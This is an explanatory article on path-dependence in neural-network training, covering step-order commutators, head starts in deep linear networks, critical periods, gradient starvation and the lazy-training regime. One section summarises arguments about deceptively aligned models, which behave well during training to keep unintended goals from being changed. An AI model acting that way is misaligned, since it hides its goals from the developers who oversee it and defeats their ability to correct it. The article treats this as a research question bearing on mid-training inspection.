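# Path-dependence in gradient descent and whether it weakens as neural networks grow

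## What path-dependence is and why model size might change it

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that produce good outputs, and nearly all developers search using some form of gradient descent. A loss function combines the network's errors on the training examples into one number, the loss. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, so moving the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss. One step is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the set of all weights, g is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which controls the step size. A long training run takes many thousands of these steps, each computed on a small batch of examples.

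Training starts from random weights, and a random shuffle decides which examples go in which batch. Both come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. Two otherwise identical runs with different seeds diverge from the first step.

A network's units are arranged in layers, and its width is the number of units in a layer. During training, the units come to respond to properties of the input that help with the task, such as an edge in a picture or the grammatical number of a noun. A feature is a property that the network computes internally and uses to produce its output.

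A training process is path-dependent if the finished network depends on the course that training took, and not only on the full training data and the architecture. Many settings of a neural network's weights fit the training data about equally well, so runs with the same final loss may end at different weights and generalise differently to inputs outside that data. If the loss were a simple bowl over the space of weights, every route downhill would end at the same point.

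### Three kinds of sensitivity

Path-dependence has three parts. Seed dependence comes from the random initial weights and the random shuffling of the data. Order dependence comes from the order of the data or the training objectives. Persistence of early features means that what the network learns first survives and influences what it learns later.

The order of even two gradient steps can affect the final weights. If a model takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, the step on B starts from weights that A has already moved, so its gradient differs slightly from the gradient at the starting point. The resulting weights differ from those produced by the reverse order, to leading order, by η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where η is the learning rate, g is a batch's gradient at the starting point, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. The terms proportional to η cancel, so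 with a small learning rate the difference is tiny after one pair of steps, but it can still be detectable. *Commutator Memory* (2026) compared language models that had trained on the same two sources in opposite orders, and used this expression to identify which model had which order in 92% of cases, against 50% by guessing. The difference faded with further training, at least along the one direction that the experiment measured.

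The reverse combination appears in a toy experiment that a commenter posted under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger. The commenter trained a small network, with two layers and a width of 500, to separate two classes of points in a plane. Training with an L1 regulariser, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, gave a different boundary than ordinary training did. The commenter then applied the penalty for only about 100 steps, and the network settled on a boundary that held for at least 5,000 further steps without it.

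The commenter concluded from this that training can have almost no seed dependence and still have high persistence. Suppose that all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same solution. Training would look perfectly reproducible across seeds, yet reaching the rare solution on purpose would take only about 50 bits of selection, which a short early nudge can supply. One can also imagine the opposite case, in which the last stretch of training sends the network to one of several solutions at random. The solution would then depend heavily on the seed and hardly at all on early features.

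Another participant in the thread agreed about the facts but would not call the case path-dependence, because the path makes no difference across the ordinary spread of random runs. Much of the disagreement about path-dependence is likewise about the term rather than the facts, and it mostly goes away once seed dependence and persistence have separate names.

### The two worlds of AI alignment

The term entered discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, largely through a talk whose transcript Evan Hubinger (2022) published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A deceptively aligned model has goals other than those its developers intend, and behaves well in training to keep those goals from being changed. Its behaviour during training does not distinguish it from a sincerely aligned model, so the training data cannot determine which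 of the two will emerge. That depends on the inductive bias of the training process, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others when both fit the data.

Hubinger thought that researchers understood inductive bias poorly, so he considered two scenarios. In a high path-dependence world, different training runs can produce very different models. Judging how likely a kind of model is then requires working out how training would produce it, including how many changes must happen in sequence and how much each one improves performance. In a low path-dependence world, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. Researchers can then ignore the intermediate steps and compare finished algorithms by their simplicity (how much it takes to specify the algorithm in the weights) and their speed (how much computation it needs when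 it runs).

He cited, as some evidence for the high path-dependence world, that fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT had generalised differently after training on the same data. For the low path-dependence world, he cited grokking, a late and abrupt switch to an exact solution, and studies in which gradient descent found particular solutions about as often as random sampling of weights did. He leaned slightly towards the low world but considered both plausible. He also said that there were other possibilities, since a training process might be predictable both from its own early stages and from other runs.

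He expected gradient descent to favour deceptive models in both worlds, so his conclusion about deception did not depend on the choice between them. Commenters contested the argument on other grounds. The choice mattered more for the remedy, because if early structure persists, developers can inspect a model and correct its goals before it can deceive them.

Hebbar and Hubinger said in their post that they were mostly agnostic about whether path-dependence is high or low. They listed three possible mechanisms for high path-dependence. First, there may be several stable ways for a network to divide up its task, with no easy way to move between them. Second, early features may "kill gradients", because once one feature has removed most of the error, little gradient is left to build an alternative. Third, some features need a long chain of components that are useless individually, so whether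 the network ever builds them depends on which components it already has. In favour of low path-dependence, they noted that sudden reorganisations like grokking could wipe out early structure, and that the task itself may determine the right way to represent it. Path-dependence may also be low because spaces with very many dimensions may contain plenty of low-loss routes between dissimilar solutions.

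They then broke path-dependence into eight claims, labelled A to H, that experiments could address separately. In the table, a circuit is a group of connected units that carries out one computation.

| Claim | Question | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| A. Variance across runs | How much do finished networks differ when only the seed changes? | Seed dependence |
| B. Sensitivity to small changes in the set-up | How much do they differ when two laboratories follow the same broad recipe with different details? | Wider than path-dependence if data or architecture differ too |
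| C. Distinct clusters | Do differing networks form a few separate groups, or a continuous spread? | The shape of the variation |
| D. Stability of clusters | Does a network stay in the group it entered early? | Persistence |
| E. Predictive power of the mid-training model | Does inspection halfway through foretell the result? | Persistence |
| F. Sensitivity to early interventions | How far can changes in the early and middle stages alter the result? | Persistence, and order dependence if the change moves data |
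| G. Survival of circuits | Do circuits from early training remain in the finished network? | Persistence |
| H. Closed-form inductive bias | Can one tell which of two networks is likelier from the networks alone, without replaying training? | All three; a "yes" points to low path-dependence |

Claim D implies that, if stable clusters exist, the effect of a weak intervention should decay almost completely, while the effect of one strong enough to push the network across the ridge into another cluster should last for the rest of training. Intermediate results should be rare.

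Hebbar and Hubinger guessed that the eight go together and suggested a possible "General factor of path dependence", but they offered no proof. They were less sure about two simpler questions: how well the middle of a run predicts its end (consistency over time), and how well a different run with slightly different settings predicts it (consistency between runs). Ranking every training process from low to high path-dependence requires assuming that the two are anti-correlated, so that runs which agree with each other depend little on their own early stages. They left open whether this is true. The toy experiment with the penalty suggests that the assumption can fail, because a training process may give similar results across seeds and still preserve the effects of an early intervention.

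Robert Kirk, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments to talk of "worlds". He wrote that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others probably are not, so the property belongs to a particular process and not to machine learning as a whole. Hubinger agreed, and added that the variation gives developers something to intervene on. Kirk also pointed out that path-dependence is easier to establish than to rule out, because two runs that disagree on a handful of inputs are enough to establish it, while ruling it out would require two networks to match on practically every input. His later post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, accordingly covers only fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model on a narrower task) and two sources of variation, data order and initialisation.

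How path-dependent training appears to be may depend on what is measured as well as on the training process. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected low path-dependence for the loss and moderate to high path-dependence for particular representations and behaviours. Another expected the path-dependence that matters for safety to come mainly from reinforcement learning, where a model's actions help determine the data it trains on next, so the effects of an early accident can compound.

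### What depends on the answer

Path-dependence matters most directly for inspecting models during training. A developer may be able to check a half-trained model for some property, say whether it answers questions honestly, but be unable to run the same check on the finished, more capable model. The early result is good evidence about the final model if early structure persists, but weak evidence if late reorganisations are common. Even when structure persists, some checks can miss it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave identical further training to language models that scored alike on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability, and found that they diverged. The cause was the data they saw at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and the standard checks had not detected its effect. A useful mid-training check has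 to measure what persists, which may not yet be visible in the model's behaviour.

Hebbar and Hubinger worried that training a bad habit out of a partly trained model might produce only "shallow patches" that later training erases. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of interventions in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens (word fragments) and introduced safety-oriented data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. When they sampled the models' answers in the ordinary way, introducing the data at 20% or 60% often gave the safest models. When they used a decoding method that discards continuations likely to turn harmful, introducing it at the start worked best. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because an earlier start also meant more safety data in total.

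Low path-dependence is instead the reassuring case for laboratories trying to reproduce each other's results. Small differences in procedure would have little effect, so a method that produced a well-behaved model in one laboratory would probably do so in another. Under high path-dependence, a laboratory might have to copy the original procedure closely. Hebbar and Hubinger suggested that this might be less of a problem if alignment and capability are tightly coupled, because a botched copy would also perform badly and its makers would notice.

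Much theoretical work predicts what trained models will be like by ranking candidate solutions on a fixed measure of simplicity, such as program length or circuit size, and assuming that training will find the top-ranked one. This reasoning is valid only to the extent that the path training takes does not affect which solution it reaches. Even if a simpler solution fits the data perfectly, gradient descent may miss it because no series of steps that each reduce the loss leads there.

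### Two arguments about size

One argument holds that path-dependence should weaken as networks grow. In a very wide network, each output adds up contributions from a huge number of units, so tiny changes to all the weights can change the output as much as training requires. If no weight moves far, the features barely change either, and the network behaves like a linear model, in which changing a weight changes the output in fixed proportion. Theorists call this lazy training. It is close to the case of the bowl, where the order of the steps doesn't affect the result once training has fitted all the data. The argument depends on how the network's outputs and learning rates are scaled as it widens. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) explains that one standard choice makes features freeze as width grows, while another keeps them changing at any size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of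 Deep Learning* (2026) notes that scaling also matters in networks of ordinary, finite width, where a larger output scale pushes training towards the lazy kind and a smaller one towards feature learning.

The counter-argument is that the mathematics is correct but doesn't apply to how models are trained in practice. The linear picture describes a network that grows while its task stays the same, but developers give larger models more data, because increasing both together gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. More data means more structure to fit and a longer training run, so the weights and features have to change more in total. A large model with a proportionately large corpus may then be no nearer to the linear case than a small model with a small one. If so, its features still form one after another, the early ones can still interfere with the later ones, and size alone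 gives no reason to expect path-dependence to weaken.

Existing experiments partly support each side. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random and sorted data orders in language models of several sizes and found smaller differences in training stability in the larger models, but stability during a run is distinct from the behaviour of the finished model. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) found that the lasting harm from misleading early data almost vanished in image classifiers that were wide enough. In language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, however, an early phase on other text still raised the final loss when the data grew with the model. This is the pattern we would expect if the counter-argument were right, but the two set-ups differ in many ways besides data growth. Harwani and Zheng also favour spare capacity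 over linearity as the explanation for the wide classifiers, with later learning using units that the early phase had left alone.

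## How early learning constrains later learning in solvable models

Some models of training are simple enough to solve on paper, so one can trace the effect of an early step or an early advantage to the end of the run. The simplest case is two gradient steps whose combined result depends on which comes first. An early advantage works by a different mechanism. When a network multiplies weights together, as every network with more than one layer does, the weights that are already large grow faster. A model can preserve an early advantage completely even when the order of its data has no effect.

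### The order of two steps

The formula for swapping two gradient steps takes only a few lines to derive. With g and H again standing for each batch's gradient and matrix of second derivatives at the starting weights θ₀, a step on A takes the weights to θ₀ − ηg_A. H_B gives the rate at which B's gradient changes as the weights move, so the gradient for B is now approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. Stepping against it gives

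θ_AB = θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A + O(η³),

where O(η³) covers terms that shrink at least as fast as the cube of the learning rate. Training on B first gives the same expression with H_A g_B in place of H_B g_A. Subtracting one from the other gives the formula:

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³).

In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) proves this for losses that are smooth near the starting point. The expression in brackets is a commutator, or Lie bracket, and is zero when the two steps commute, at least to this order.

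The order of two training examples can change the final weights of a linear model. Here the model has three weights, all starting at zero, and predicts w·x. Its loss on one example is ½(w·x − y)², where y is the target. Example A has input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, example B has input (1, 1, 0) and target 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. If A comes first, the prediction is too low by 1 and the weights move to (0.1, 0, 0). The model then predicts 0.1 for B, so the second step subtracts 0.01 from each of the first two weights, giving (0.09, −0.01, 0). If B comes first, the prediction of 0 is already correct, so the weights stay at zero until the step on A moves them to (0.1, 0, 0).

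The two orders differ by (−0.01, −0.01, 0). In the formula, H_B g_A is (−1, −1, 0) and H_A g_B is zero, and multiplying by η² = 0.01 gives the same difference. The formula has no remainder here because the loss is quadratic.

For any two examples in a linear model of this kind, the bracket equals (x_A·x_B)(e_A x_B − e_B x_A), where e is the prediction minus the target. If the inputs are orthogonal, x_A·x_B is zero and order has no effect. Order can therefore matter even in a linear model, but only when the inputs overlap. In the linear example the effect is also temporary, because both orders reach the same weights if training continues until the model fits both examples.

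Order has a much larger effect when data comes in blocks than it does for a single pair of steps. With n steps on A followed by n steps on B, every step on A precedes every step on B, and the difference grows to about (nη)² times the bracket, as long as the approximation holds. At a learning rate of 0.001, this multiplies the bracket by one millionth for one pair of steps and by one hundredth for two blocks of 100 steps. Random shuffling puts A before B about as often as B before A, so most of these contributions cancel.

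In *Commute Your Domains*, Rukhovich and colleagues (2025) consider the limiting case in which the training flows for all data sources commute. The result would then depend only on how much data from each source was used, so one could train on the sources one after another in any order. They take ordinary forgetting as a sign that real flows do not commute, since a network trained on a new task usually gets worse at the old one.

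The formula describes training only near the starting weights, and Sweeney tested how far from them it remains useful. Sweeney used the bracket at the starting weights to predict which order of two text sources would give a Llama model with 1 billion weights the lower loss on a third source. Training changed only part of the model's last layer. The prediction was right in 93.0% of 1,020 trials after one step on each source, 81.5% after 20 steps on each and 65.3% after 50. Chance accuracy is 50%, so after 100 updates the prediction had lost most of its advantage over guessing. The decline is little evidence that the order effect itself had faded, because accuracy would also fall if the effect had merely changed direction.

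### Optimisers with memory

Plain gradient descent uses each gradient once and discards it. The optimisers that developers normally use keep a running average of past gradients, which changes the size of the order effect. The simplest, momentum, updates the average at each step by m ← βm + (1 − β)g, with β often set to 0.9, and then moves the weights by −ηm. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, keeps a similar average and also rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

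With momentum, a gradient keeps moving the weights after the step that computed it. By the end of a window of K steps, a gradient g from step r has moved the weights by −η(1 − β^(K−r+1))g. With β = 0.9 and 16 steps, the factor in brackets is 0.815 for the first gradient and 0.1 for the last. Swapping two batches swaps their factors, so the end point changes in proportion to η, whereas under plain gradient descent it would change in proportion to η².

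In the linear example, with the same learning rate and an average that starts at zero, A followed by B ends at (0.0189, −0.0001, 0), and B followed by A ends at (0.01, 0, 0). Halving the learning rate roughly halves this gap, whereas under plain gradient descent it would cut the gap to a quarter.

Sweeney (2026) proves in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that the effect of data order is first-order in the learning rate for a broad class of optimisers with memory, provided the first-order contributions do not cancel. The class includes AdamW under a smoothness condition. In measurements on Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion weights, the order effect scaled as the learning rate to the power 0.998 with momentum and 1.988 without it, close to the predicted 1 and 2. Lengthening the averaging period as the learning rate fell restored the second-order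 behaviour, with a power of 1.960, which isolates the memory as the cause. The optimiser's memory probably also explains why, in the earlier experiment with AdamW, the plain bracket predicted the better order only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps per source.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison between datasets. In another experiment, Sweeney fine-tuned a small Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, the mixtures differed by about 0.0013 in average loss on held-out text, while the standard deviation across shuffles was 0.0042. In about 44% of comparisons between one shuffle of each mixture, the mixture with the higher average loss had the lower loss.

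This does make results depend on the seed, but the effect need not last. If training continues on other batches, the running average applies the rest of each gradient to the parameters, and under plain momentum the factors for early and late gradients all approach 1. This is why Sweeney's theorem covers a short window. Independent reshuffling in later windows can average the effect out, but an order that favours the same source in every window can make it accumulate.

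### How a head start persists

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two pathways, each the product of two equal weights. The pathways contribute u = a² and v = b², the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − u − v)². Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero, each weight grows at a rate equal to the remaining error e = 1 − u − v times the other weight in its pathway, so u grows at the rate 2ue and v at the rate 2ve.

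Both contributions therefore grow by the same percentage at every moment, so their ratio never changes. If they start at 0.01 and 0.0001, the ratio is 100 to 1, and training ends with about 0.990 in one pathway and 0.010 in the other. Nothing in the data favours the first pathway. A random difference in the starting weights, too small to matter to the output at the time, determined almost all of this split.

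With a single weight in each pathway, both contributions would grow at the same absolute rate, e. The difference between them would stay at 0.0099, so when their total reached 1, they would be nearly equal, at about 0.505 and 0.495. More generally, the contribution of a pathway of L equal weights grows at the rate L·u^(2 − 2/L)·e. The exponent is 0 for one weight, 1 for two and greater than 1 for three or more, so with three or more weights the leading pathway's contribution also grows faster in percentage terms.

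| Weights in each pathway | Growth rate of u | What stays constant | Final contributions from starts of 0.01 and 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | u − v | 0.505 and 0.495 |
| 2 | 2ue | u / v | 0.990 and 0.010 |
| 3 | 3u^(4/3)e | v^(−1/3) − u^(−1/3) | 0.9998 and 0.0002 |

All three networks give the correct output in training, so testing them on the training data cannot distinguish them. The split between pathways matters if they respond to different properties of the input. For example, one might respond to colour and the other to shape, with the two always agreeing in training. On a new input where they disagree, the second network in the table would rely almost entirely on either colour or shape, depending on which pathway happened to start ahead.

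The example also shows that persistence can occur without order dependence. Both pathways always receive the same error signal, so no sequence of targets can change the ratio between them. Training first towards 0.5 and then towards 1 gives the same split as training towards 1 throughout.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) places this behaviour in a wider class. It covers models whose loss depends on quantities w computed from the trained weights x, for instance by w = x². If the gradient flows for the separate components of w commute, gradient flow on x is equivalent to mirror flow on w, a version of gradient flow in distorted coordinates. For squared weights, the natural coordinate is the logarithm of each contribution, so equal pushes preserve ratios. The distortion depends on the starting weights and the formula for w, but not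 on the loss, and the equivalence holds even when the loss changes during training.

In linear regression with more unknowns than examples, this theory shows that training reaches the solution that fits the data and minimises a fixed function determined by the starting weights. One can therefore calculate the solution without replaying the run, much as Hebbar and Hubinger's claim H requires. With infinitely small steps, training from the same starting weights on the same examples in a different order takes a different path to the same solution, provided that it eventually fits them all.

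### Critical periods in deep linear networks

The two-pathway example is a small deep linear network, meaning one with several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. Such a network can compute only linear functions of its input, however many layers it has, but its training is nonlinear because the output depends on the product of the layers' weights.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for a network with one hidden layer. They split the task into modes, each of which pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output. The strength s of a mode measures how strongly the two patterns vary together in the data. If a and b are the sizes of the weights into and out of the hidden layer for one mode, then

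τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The quantity a² − b² stays constant throughout. When a and b are equal, the learned strength u = ab follows τ du/dt = 2u(s − u). It rises slowly while u is small, then steeply, then levels off at s. Starting from a small value ε, the time to come within ε of s is approximately (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so a mode of twice the strength takes roughly half as long.

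The network learns strong modes first and weak ones later, in a series of plateaus and sudden improvements. In the solved case, early modes do not interfere with later ones, because each mode uses its own direction in the hidden layer and evolves independently. Given enough hidden units, the network ends at the same input-output map whichever mode it learned first, so learning in stages is not by itself evidence of path-dependence.

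Interference appears once two pathways can learn the same mode. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, used this arrangement to study critical periods, early stretches of development in which a temporary deprivation does permanent damage. The classic example is a kitten that loses vision in an eye after experimenters cover it early in life. For a pathway with D layers, let p be the size of its weights for one mode in the last layer and q the size in each of the other layers. The equations are

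τ dq/dt = q^(D−2) p (S − Ω) and τ dp/dt = q^(D−1) (S − Ω),

where S is the strength of the mode and Ω is the sum of what both pathways have learned of it. With D = 2 these are Saxe's equations, with a shared error in place of a private one. The difference q² − p² again stays constant.

Kleinman and colleagues integrated these equations for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data). When they froze one pathway, B, for the first 15 epochs, the other pathway, A, learned more of the mode, and this imbalance grew as depth increased from 2 to 13 layers. Freezing B from epoch 100 to epoch 115 had a negligible effect.

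They then trained full networks with four layers per pathway and 100 units per layer on a task with eight modes, and blocked pathway B for 150 epochs at a time. While blocked, B received no gradient but still contributed to the network's output, so A had to learn only what B did not already supply.

| Block on pathway B | Result at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Epochs 0 to 150 | A holds all the modes |
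| Epochs 400 to 550 | The pathways share the four strongest modes equally, and A holds the four weakest |
| Epochs 750 to 900 | The pathways share all the modes equally |

The middle row shows that each mode in this model has its own critical period, which ends when the pathways have learned that mode rather than at a fixed age of the network. The critical periods of strong modes end first because the network learns those modes first. Once a mode is learned, its error S − Ω is zero, so there is no gradient for a block to withhold.

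The two-weight example fits the same account. If both pathways start at 0.0001, with τ = 1, and the second is frozen until the first reaches 0.01, the freeze lasts about 2.3 units of time. The first pathway is then 100 times as large as the second, and the final split is again 0.990 to 0.010. A freeze of the same length after training would change nothing.

In another experiment, Kleinman and colleagues showed that the blocked pathway could still learn. They blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed one mode from A. After the block ended, B learned that mode and none of the others, because A had left no error on the others. Guillery had found the same pattern in animals in 1972, when he damaged part of the retina of the uncovered eye.

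In all of these cases the whole network ends up computing the same function, and only the division between pathways differs. To test whether training history can also change generalisation, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, in which a network reconstructs a table of numbers from a sample of its entries. The network represented the 100-by-100 table as a product of several matrices. They trained it first on a table of rank 10, meaning one that combines ten independent patterns, and then on one of rank 5.

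With 2,000 known entries and a deep enough network, a long first phase on a rank-10 task raised the error on the unseen entries. The network had learned too many patterns, and it kept them because it could fit the known entries of the new table without removing them. A first task of rank 2 or rank 5 did not raise the error, and neither did the rank-10 task if the switch came before the network had learned many of its patterns.

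A network with only one matrix showed no effect of the first task. Training such a network changes only the observed entries, so its predictions for the missing ones are equally poor with or without the earlier task. Trained from scratch, it had an error of 0.795 on the rank-5 table, compared with 0.0001 for a network with three matrices. Depth lets the network fill in missing entries, but it also makes the network sensitive to what it learned first.

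The effect vanished when the number of known entries rose to 3,000 or 4,000. With so many constraints, the network eventually found the correct rank-5 table regardless of what it had learned before. This complicates the argument that larger datasets preserve path-dependence by keeping networks out of the linear regime, because more data can also reduce path-dependence by leaving fewer solutions that fit the data. However, the size of the table was fixed in this experiment, whereas a larger text corpus also brings new things to learn.

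### Gradient starvation

The pathways above interfere with each other because they share an error. Two features inside an ordinary network can interfere in the same way. A feature that has already removed most of the error leaves little gradient for other features, which is the "kill gradients" mechanism on Hebbar and Hubinger's list. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

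Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, makes the effect easy to quantify. For a task with two classes, let m be the network's output on an example, with its sign set so that a positive value is correct. The example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m = 0 and about 0.0067 when m = 5. Once one feature has brought m to 5, the example contributes about 75 times less to the learning of every other feature than it did at m = 0. The contribution never reaches zero, so the network can in principle still learn a rival feature, but this may take far longer than the training run allows.

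Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to j. They proved that when two overlapping features differ in strength, the stronger starves the weaker. The proof assumes cross-entropy loss, a penalty on large weights, and a linearised model, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the starting weights.

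For a linearised model with such a penalty, the loss is convex with a single minimum, so training reaches the same solution by any route. Starvation in the theorem therefore comes from the stronger feature's strength in the data and in the starting network, not from path-dependence. That feature would dominate even if training had learned the weaker one first. If very wide networks do become linear, their path-dependence may fade while starvation remains.

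Gradient starvation can still contribute to path-dependence in networks whose features change during training. When such a network learns one feature, the second may not exist yet, and the gradient may be too small to ever form it. The network then keeps relying on whichever feature it learned first. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two curved clusters of points in a plane. When a small shift of the points let a straight line separate the clusters, the network learned to use only the horizontal position. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding several common regularisers did not help.

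The same study also tested images of handwritten digits in which colour predicted the label in training but indicated the wrong label in the test. The label depended on the digit's shape, with enough noise that shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test images. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which keeps the gradient from dying away, raised this to 68.4%. The network trained with this penalty had still learned colour, and did just as badly as the ordinarily trained one when only colour was available. But it had also learned shape, which had more influence on its predictions when both were present. Every method was tuned with access to the test set, so the figures show that starvation was limiting the use of shape, but not how well the penalty would work in practice.

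These experiments compare features of different strengths. They don't show that the network would have kept relying on the weaker feature if it had learned that feature first, which persistence would require.

### What the models leave out

The most serious omission from these models is step size. Under gradient flow, a conserved quantity preserves a head start, but large steps break the conservation law. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies the consequences for networks with several pathways. A solution's sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss around it. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle at a solution whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots by more than the last.

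Kim and Lee proved that, when pathways have more than two layers, a solution that uses one pathway is sharper than one that divides the output among several. For two pathways of three layers and a target of 1, the sharpness is 3 if one pathway produces the whole output and about 2.38 if each produces half. Learning rates between about 0.67 and 0.84 therefore make the first solution unstable but not the second. In their simulations, training at such rates began as usual, with one pathway becoming dominant. The weights then began to oscillate, which gradually shifted some of the output back to the other pathway until the solution was flat enough to be stable. Kim and Lee saw the same behaviour in a small network with a nonlinear activation function.

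So a head start that looks permanent halfway through training may disappear later, and whether it does can depend on the learning rate. But at intermediate rates, the rebalancing stops partway. With exactly two layers, every split has the same sharpness, so differences in sharpness can't cause large steps to undo the earlier example's split of 0.990 and 0.010.

The other simplifications are harder to assess. Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs, small learning rates and starting weights that already line up with the modes. Their curves matched those of a nonlinear network on the same task fairly well, but they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. Kleinman and colleagues found similar critical periods with two common nonlinear functions. Neither result covers features that a network must build from other features, where early learning might help later learning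 instead of displacing it.

The models also do not establish what happens as networks grow. In the gradient-flow equations, greater depth increases the advantage of a head start, but the equations for a single mode do not include layer width.

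## Why very wide networks can behave like linear models

The lazy-training argument depends on how a network scales the sum of its units' contributions. Under one scaling, the amount each unit changes during training approaches zero as width grows. Then the products of weights that let a head start compound in the two-pathway example no longer matter, and training follows the equations of a linear model.

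### One gradient step in a wide network

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

The sum runs over the units, x is the input, wᵢ holds the weights into unit i, aᵢ is that unit's output weight, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. All the weights start as independent random numbers of typical size 1. Before training, the n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their total has typical size √n. Dividing by √n therefore keeps the starting output about the same size at any width.

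Suppose the output on x is wrong by e. The gradient of the squared loss is eφ(wᵢ·x)/√n for the output weight aᵢ and e aᵢφ′(wᵢ·x)x/√n for the input weights wᵢ, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Each weight moves by the learning rate η times its gradient, so the movement shrinks as 1/√n. Weights of size 1 move by roughly 0.01ηe with 10,000 units and roughly 0.001ηe with a million.

The output still changes by an amount that does not depend on width. Every weight moves in the direction that reduces the error on x, so these movements do not cancel as the starting weights did. Each unit's contribution to the output changes by about 1/√n (the movement) times 1/√n (the scaling), which is 1/n, and there are n such changes to add up.

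The same step also moves the output on any other input z, by −ηK(x, z)e plus smaller terms, where

K(x, z) = (1/n) Σ [φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·z) + aᵢ²φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·z)(x·z)].

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named this quantity the neural tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). For a network of any shape, it is the inner product of the gradient of the output on x and the gradient of the output on z, both taken with respect to all the weights. Training on x changes the output on z a lot when the kernel is large and not at all when it is zero.

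K is an average over n units, so by the law of large numbers it is nearly the same for every random initialization when n is large. During training, each term in the average changes by about 1/√n, so the average changes by at most about that much. At infinite width, K is the same for every initialization and stays constant throughout training. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) makes a similar rough estimate for one hidden layer, then gives the result for deeper networks, which Jacot and colleagues had proved.

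The smaller terms come from the curvature of f, mainly from aᵢ and wᵢ changing at the same time. Each changes by about 1/√n, so the product of their changes is about 1/n for each unit. Multiplying by the 1/√n in front of the sum and adding over n units gives a total of about 1/√n, which also goes to zero as the network widens.

What remains is the linearised model, the first-order expansion of the network around its starting weights θ₀:

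f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

This model is linear in the weights θ, though usually not in the input x. Its features are the entries of ∇f₀(x), the gradient of the output with respect to θ at initialization. The random initialization fixes these features before the network sees any data. Training can change each feature's coefficient but can't add or alter features, so the same features remain available regardless of what the network learns first.

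A head start no longer compounds either, because each feature's growth rate per unit of error keeps its starting value.

### The conditions behind the result

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant for a finite dataset as long as the total push on the outputs during training stays bounded. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) then bounded the gap between the real network and its linearised version. For squared loss, a fixed dataset and a kernel with no zero eigenvalue on the training data, the largest gap in output at any time during training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

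Their result also needs a learning rate η below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the kernel on the training data. The linear example from the previous section, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), shows where such a limit comes from. The kernel of a linear model is the inner product of the inputs, so its matrix on these two examples has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The eigenvalues are about 2.62 and 0.38, and the threshold is 2/3. When each step uses both examples, it multiplies one part of the error by 1 − 2.62η and the other by 1 − 0.38η. If η is too large, the first factor falls below −1 and that part of the error grows.

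Large steps in a nonlinear network can cause divergence, but they can also move the weights far enough to change the kernel. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) mentions an earlier toy model in which a large learning rate takes the network out of the linear regime after a time that grows only with the logarithm of width. Results for an infinitely wide network trained for a fixed number of steps do not rule out the same behavior in a finite network trained for long enough.

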